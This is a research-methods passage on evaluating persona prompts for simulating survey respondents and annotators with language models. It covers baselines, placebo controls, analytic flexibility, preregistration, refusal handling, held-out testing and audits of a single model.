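Repeated runs help least because they can't show whether another model would rank the texts differently. They are still worth including on a small scale, since a researcher needs them to calculate a noise-to-signal ratio or to check whether a single answer is stable.

Near-identical paraphrases of a prompt make a result look more robust than it is, and a paraphrase that adds a new criterion changes what is being measured. Kishore suggests fixing the rating criteria first, then varying irrelevant features such as the order of the descriptions and the output format. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent. Six to ten versions give a much steadier estimate than three or four.

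A study should also vary the persona cue. Weeber and colleagues found that names, explicit labels and conversation histories led to different conclusions about bias. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of signalling a group with a single cue, such as a name or a dialect. If a gain appears with only one cue, the claim should be about that cue, not the group.

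Crossing every factor quickly becomes unmanageable. Five models, four datasets, six wordings, three cues and three seeds make 1,080 combinations before the researcher has chosen any groups. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) needs fewer runs because it randomly assigns each simulated respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three persona formats. It also shuffles the order of the questions and of the persona's attributes. The average then covers many versions of the prompt without extra runs, although estimates for any one version are less precise. Models and datasets are most worth crossing in full, because their interaction can reverse the result.

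### Choosing baselines

A baseline with no persona is essential and takes little compute. Occhipinti and colleagues ran each text once without a persona and compared that one prediction with every group's ratings. A second useful baseline is a generic prompt to answer as an unspecified human respondent, like the one Abels and colleagues used. If that prompt produces most of the improvement, the country and demographics add little.

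The study should also score a random or flat prediction and the survey average, which beat the models in Ratto's test.

It also helps to know how closely people match each other. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeatedly split a human sample in half and measured the distance between the halves' distributions of answers. On a scale measuring belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart on average, while simulated samples were 0.19 from the human one. On a second scale, about racial preferences, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07. The simulated samples' distance of 0.07 is more than twice the distance between the human halves, though it would look excellent without that comparison.

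None of these baselines helps if the personas describe the wrong people. The profiles should describe the people who gave the answers, but in five of Beck and colleagues' datasets they were borrowed from other people.

### Placebo controls

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* that persona studies need a control like the placebo in a drug trial, which separates the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated. If a model's answers change when the prompt mentions Morocco, they might also change when it mentions a detail unrelated to culture, such as house number 44.

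They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural (country, personal name, food and word for a relative) and five were placebos (disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet and house number). Each kind had 30 values and five wordings. The questions came from four datasets. Answers should depend on culture in two of them, one about regional etiquette and one about inferences that Americans and Indians may draw differently, but not in the other two, which covered science exam questions and everyday moral judgments. With 50 questions from each dataset, each model had to give 270,000 answers.

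A model that used the cues sensibly would change its answers most when it received cultural cues on cultural questions, and very little otherwise. Only GPT-4 came close, though its answers still varied on the moral judgments. The other three models' answers varied on both types of dataset, about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. Naming a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 answers to science questions.

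Llama's explanations suggest how this happens. One question was whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt described a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama answered that the sentence was acceptable as a piece of language. When the language was Java, it answered that picking the roses was morally unacceptable.

This is strong evidence that a change in answers does not by itself show an effect of culture. It is weaker evidence that cultural cues have no useful effect, because the study mainly measured how much answers varied, not whether they became more accurate. Naming a country could change as many answers as giving a house number, but more of those changes could be improvements. The contrast between models is also a little uncertain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted Llama's and Mistral's answers from longer texts and got three wrong in a check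 of 50, whereas the two GPT models gave their answers directly. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that some questions in the supposedly neutral datasets were culturally sensitive, so part of the variation there may have been reasonable.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) reached a partly contrary conclusion in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*. They had GPT-4o and Claude rate the offensiveness and politeness of texts from POPQUORN, using either the real raters' demographics or a placebo profile with a height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys. The placebos changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographics did, especially for offensiveness.

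However, some demographic attributes had a distinctive effect, while no particular height or star sign did. Claude's politeness ratings differed from its default ratings by 0.16 points for personas aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that demographic prompts change ratings more systematically than placebos such as height and star sign do.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that irrelevant details can change answers about as much as relevant ones. Schäfer and colleagues also tested whether the changes followed a pattern, but they measured only the size of each change from the model's default ratings, not its direction. Their test therefore can't show that Claude's ratings for older personas were closer to older people's. A placebo control is most informative when the researcher scores it against human answers.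 If accuracy is 0.50 without a persona, 0.54 with one and 0.53 with a placebo, only 0.01 of the 0.04 gain comes from what the persona describes.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. A later paper, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), gave nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters an irrelevant name or favourite colour before 27 sets of factual, reasoning and mathematical questions. Depending on the model and the type of detail, this significantly changed performance on 14 to 59% of the sets, and larger models were no more robust. These percentages are probably somewhat high because they count the worst result among 12 names or six colours, which can be bad by chance. But irrelevant details also lowered performance on average in a mixed-effects regression. GPT-4's relative stability in 2024 is therefore no reason to skip the placebo with a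 large current model.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows that changing one attribute can also change answers related to another. For example, making a persona older might also lead the model to answer as if the persona were more religious. A placebo attribute, such as a house number, would not reveal this effect. A researcher who wants to isolate age needs to specify the other attributes in the prompt and check that answers related to them stay the same.

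### Analytic flexibility

A researcher who simulates survey respondents must choose a model, a temperature, a prompt, the persona details and a way to handle bad answers. Many of these choices are defensible, and the freedom to make them is called analytic flexibility. This flexibility becomes a problem when different choices give different results and the paper reports only one of them.

Cummins measured how large the problem can be by simulating 85 real people on two scales, one for belief in a just world and one for gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The study used 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperature or reasoning settings, three amounts of demographic information and three ways of grouping the questions. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from -0.40 to 0.78 across the simulated configurations.

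The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 reduced the correlation to -0.18. Randomness in the answers does not explain the full range of correlations, because the configurations with a temperature of 0 covered the same range.

But the human figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the human sample in two, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated samples typically missed by 0.26, so they were roughly as accurate as a survey of about 42 people. However, the configuration that most often beat the human half-sample used no demographic information, so its success doesn't support using personas.

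No configuration was best for all purposes. Configurations that were better at ranking people on the just-world scale tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. A researcher therefore has to decide what the simulation is for before choosing the settings.

Cummins then reran the study in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one of a person's twelve interview answers from the other eleven. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Another careful team could therefore have reported a much weaker finding, although the original was not necessarily wrong.

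Researchers who test several models can still choose ones that give the result they want. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) examined anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong reverse effect, in which estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

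Some findings hold up across many specifications. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, compared 600 specifications across six models on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases. However, on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated difference was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. The most influential choice also depended on the topic. For gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation and the model 6.5%, while for the other two questions the model mattered most. Publishing the results of every specification, as they did, lets readers see that they can rely on the direction of the difference but not its size.

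### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Psychologists took up the practice after a 2015 project repeated published studies and got significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro argues that experiments on language models need preregistration even more, because another attempt costs cents and takes seconds.

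Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report the full text of every prompt, the settings, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding answers. They must also separate tests of a hypothesis from exploration, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but readers need to know, because the final prompt may have performed best by chance.

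Luck can account for much of the measured gain of the best persona prompt. Suppose 20 persona prompts have no real effect and the measured gain of each has a standard error of 0.01. The best of the 20 will show a gain of about 0.019 on average, but its expected gain on new data is zero.

Preregistration is easy to cheat in these studies, because someone could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register the analysis that worked, and nobody would be able to tell. Cheating would be much harder if the registered test used a model that has not yet been released, or human answers that nobody has collected yet.

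### Versions, refusals and missing answers

A study can only be repeated if others know exactly which model it used. "GPT-4" covers several versions, so Vaccaro asks for the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and the date of access. For open models, the record should include the exact file and any quantisation. Kishore also recommends keeping the raw outputs so that others can check the scoring even after a hosted model is no longer available.

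Published studies often omit such details. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from eight leading journals, which used language models for 50 measurement tasks. Most tasks were annotation, and only two papers simulated survey respondents. The papers explained for only six tasks how they turned the model's text into a number or category, and reported no validation for eight.

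How a study handles refusals can bias its results. One paper in the review discarded texts that triggered a content filter, which removes the most sensitive texts, on which groups may disagree most. Another asked again until the model gave a number, which hides that the model usually declines. Schäfer and colleagues recorded failed answers as "not offensive" or "not polite", which hardly mattered with 25 failures in the whole study. But if a model refused to rate the worst 10% of comments, the same rule would make it look far too lenient.

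Researchers should choose their rule for handling refusals before they see the results, and they should report the refusal rate for each model and persona so that readers can work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose a model answers 86% of the questions and has an average alignment score of 0.80 on them. Its average over all the questions would be 0.69 if it scored 0 on the rest, and 0.83 if it scored 1. Two models whose ranges overlap can't be ranked without assumptions about the missing answers. Comparing them only on questions that both answered is fairer, but the conclusion then applies only to those questions.

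### Interactions, held-out data and groups

A mixed-effects model with a term for each text can estimate the interactions. With only a few models or datasets, these estimates are very uncertain, so the paper should also report the gain for every combination. In the example of models A and B, the reversal was visible from just four numbers.

A study can test whether its findings generalise to new questions or new models only if it holds some out. Zhou and colleagues used 181 questions to learn how tuning changes the effect of each persona attribute. In six of seven pairs of base and tuned models, the learned pattern predicted answers to 45 new questions better than a single multiplier for all attributes, though the improvement was clearly significant in only two. But when they used one pair's pattern to predict another pair's answers, adjusting only its overall strength, it did worse than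 the single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

A similar problem arose within models. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, relearning the pattern gave better predictions than rescaling the old one in all six pairs they tested. Changing the examples or the country in the prompt often caused less of a problem. Holding out questions is therefore enough to support a claim about new questions, but a claim about new models requires holding out a whole model family, and a claim about new datasets requires holding out a whole dataset.

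A study also needs to report a separate result for each group, with an interval and the number of people it is based on. In the offensiveness data that Schäfer and colleagues used, 3,396 of the 4,500 ratings came from White people, so their ratings would dominate any overall average. Only 17 came from Arab Americans, far too few to support any conclusion about how well a model represents them.

Agreement between models cannot replace comparison with human ratings. Kishore simulated three models that all had a built-in preference for longer texts. For each standard deviation of length, their scores rose 0.23 points more than human raters' scores did. The models agreed well with each other and, by the usual measures, with the humans. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. Persona studies can run the same check with features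 such as dialect, profanity or the group a text mentions.

### Audits of a single system

Some studies only need to describe particular models. A company that uses one model to moderate comments wants to know how that model behaves, and would learn little from testing four others. The analysis can then treat the model as fixed rather than as a sample from a population of models. In Kishore's example, the generalizability coefficient for three models and four wordings rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the claim covers only those three models.

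With enough texts, the variance of one fixed model's average gain across datasets is $(\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}})/D$. With the standard deviations used earlier and four datasets, the standard error is 0.018, the same as for the study with five models, but the result applies only to that model. If the company cares only about comments on its own site, it can use a single dataset drawn from them. With 1,000 comments and the same variation between texts as before, the standard error falls to about 0.006.

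For the narrower claim, the company doesn't need to test more models, but it still needs varied wordings, a placebo and separate results for each group. It also needs ratings from the people who read its site, since public ratings from another country could make the persona look better or worse than it is. If it uses a hosted model, it should repeat the audit periodically to catch unannounced updates.
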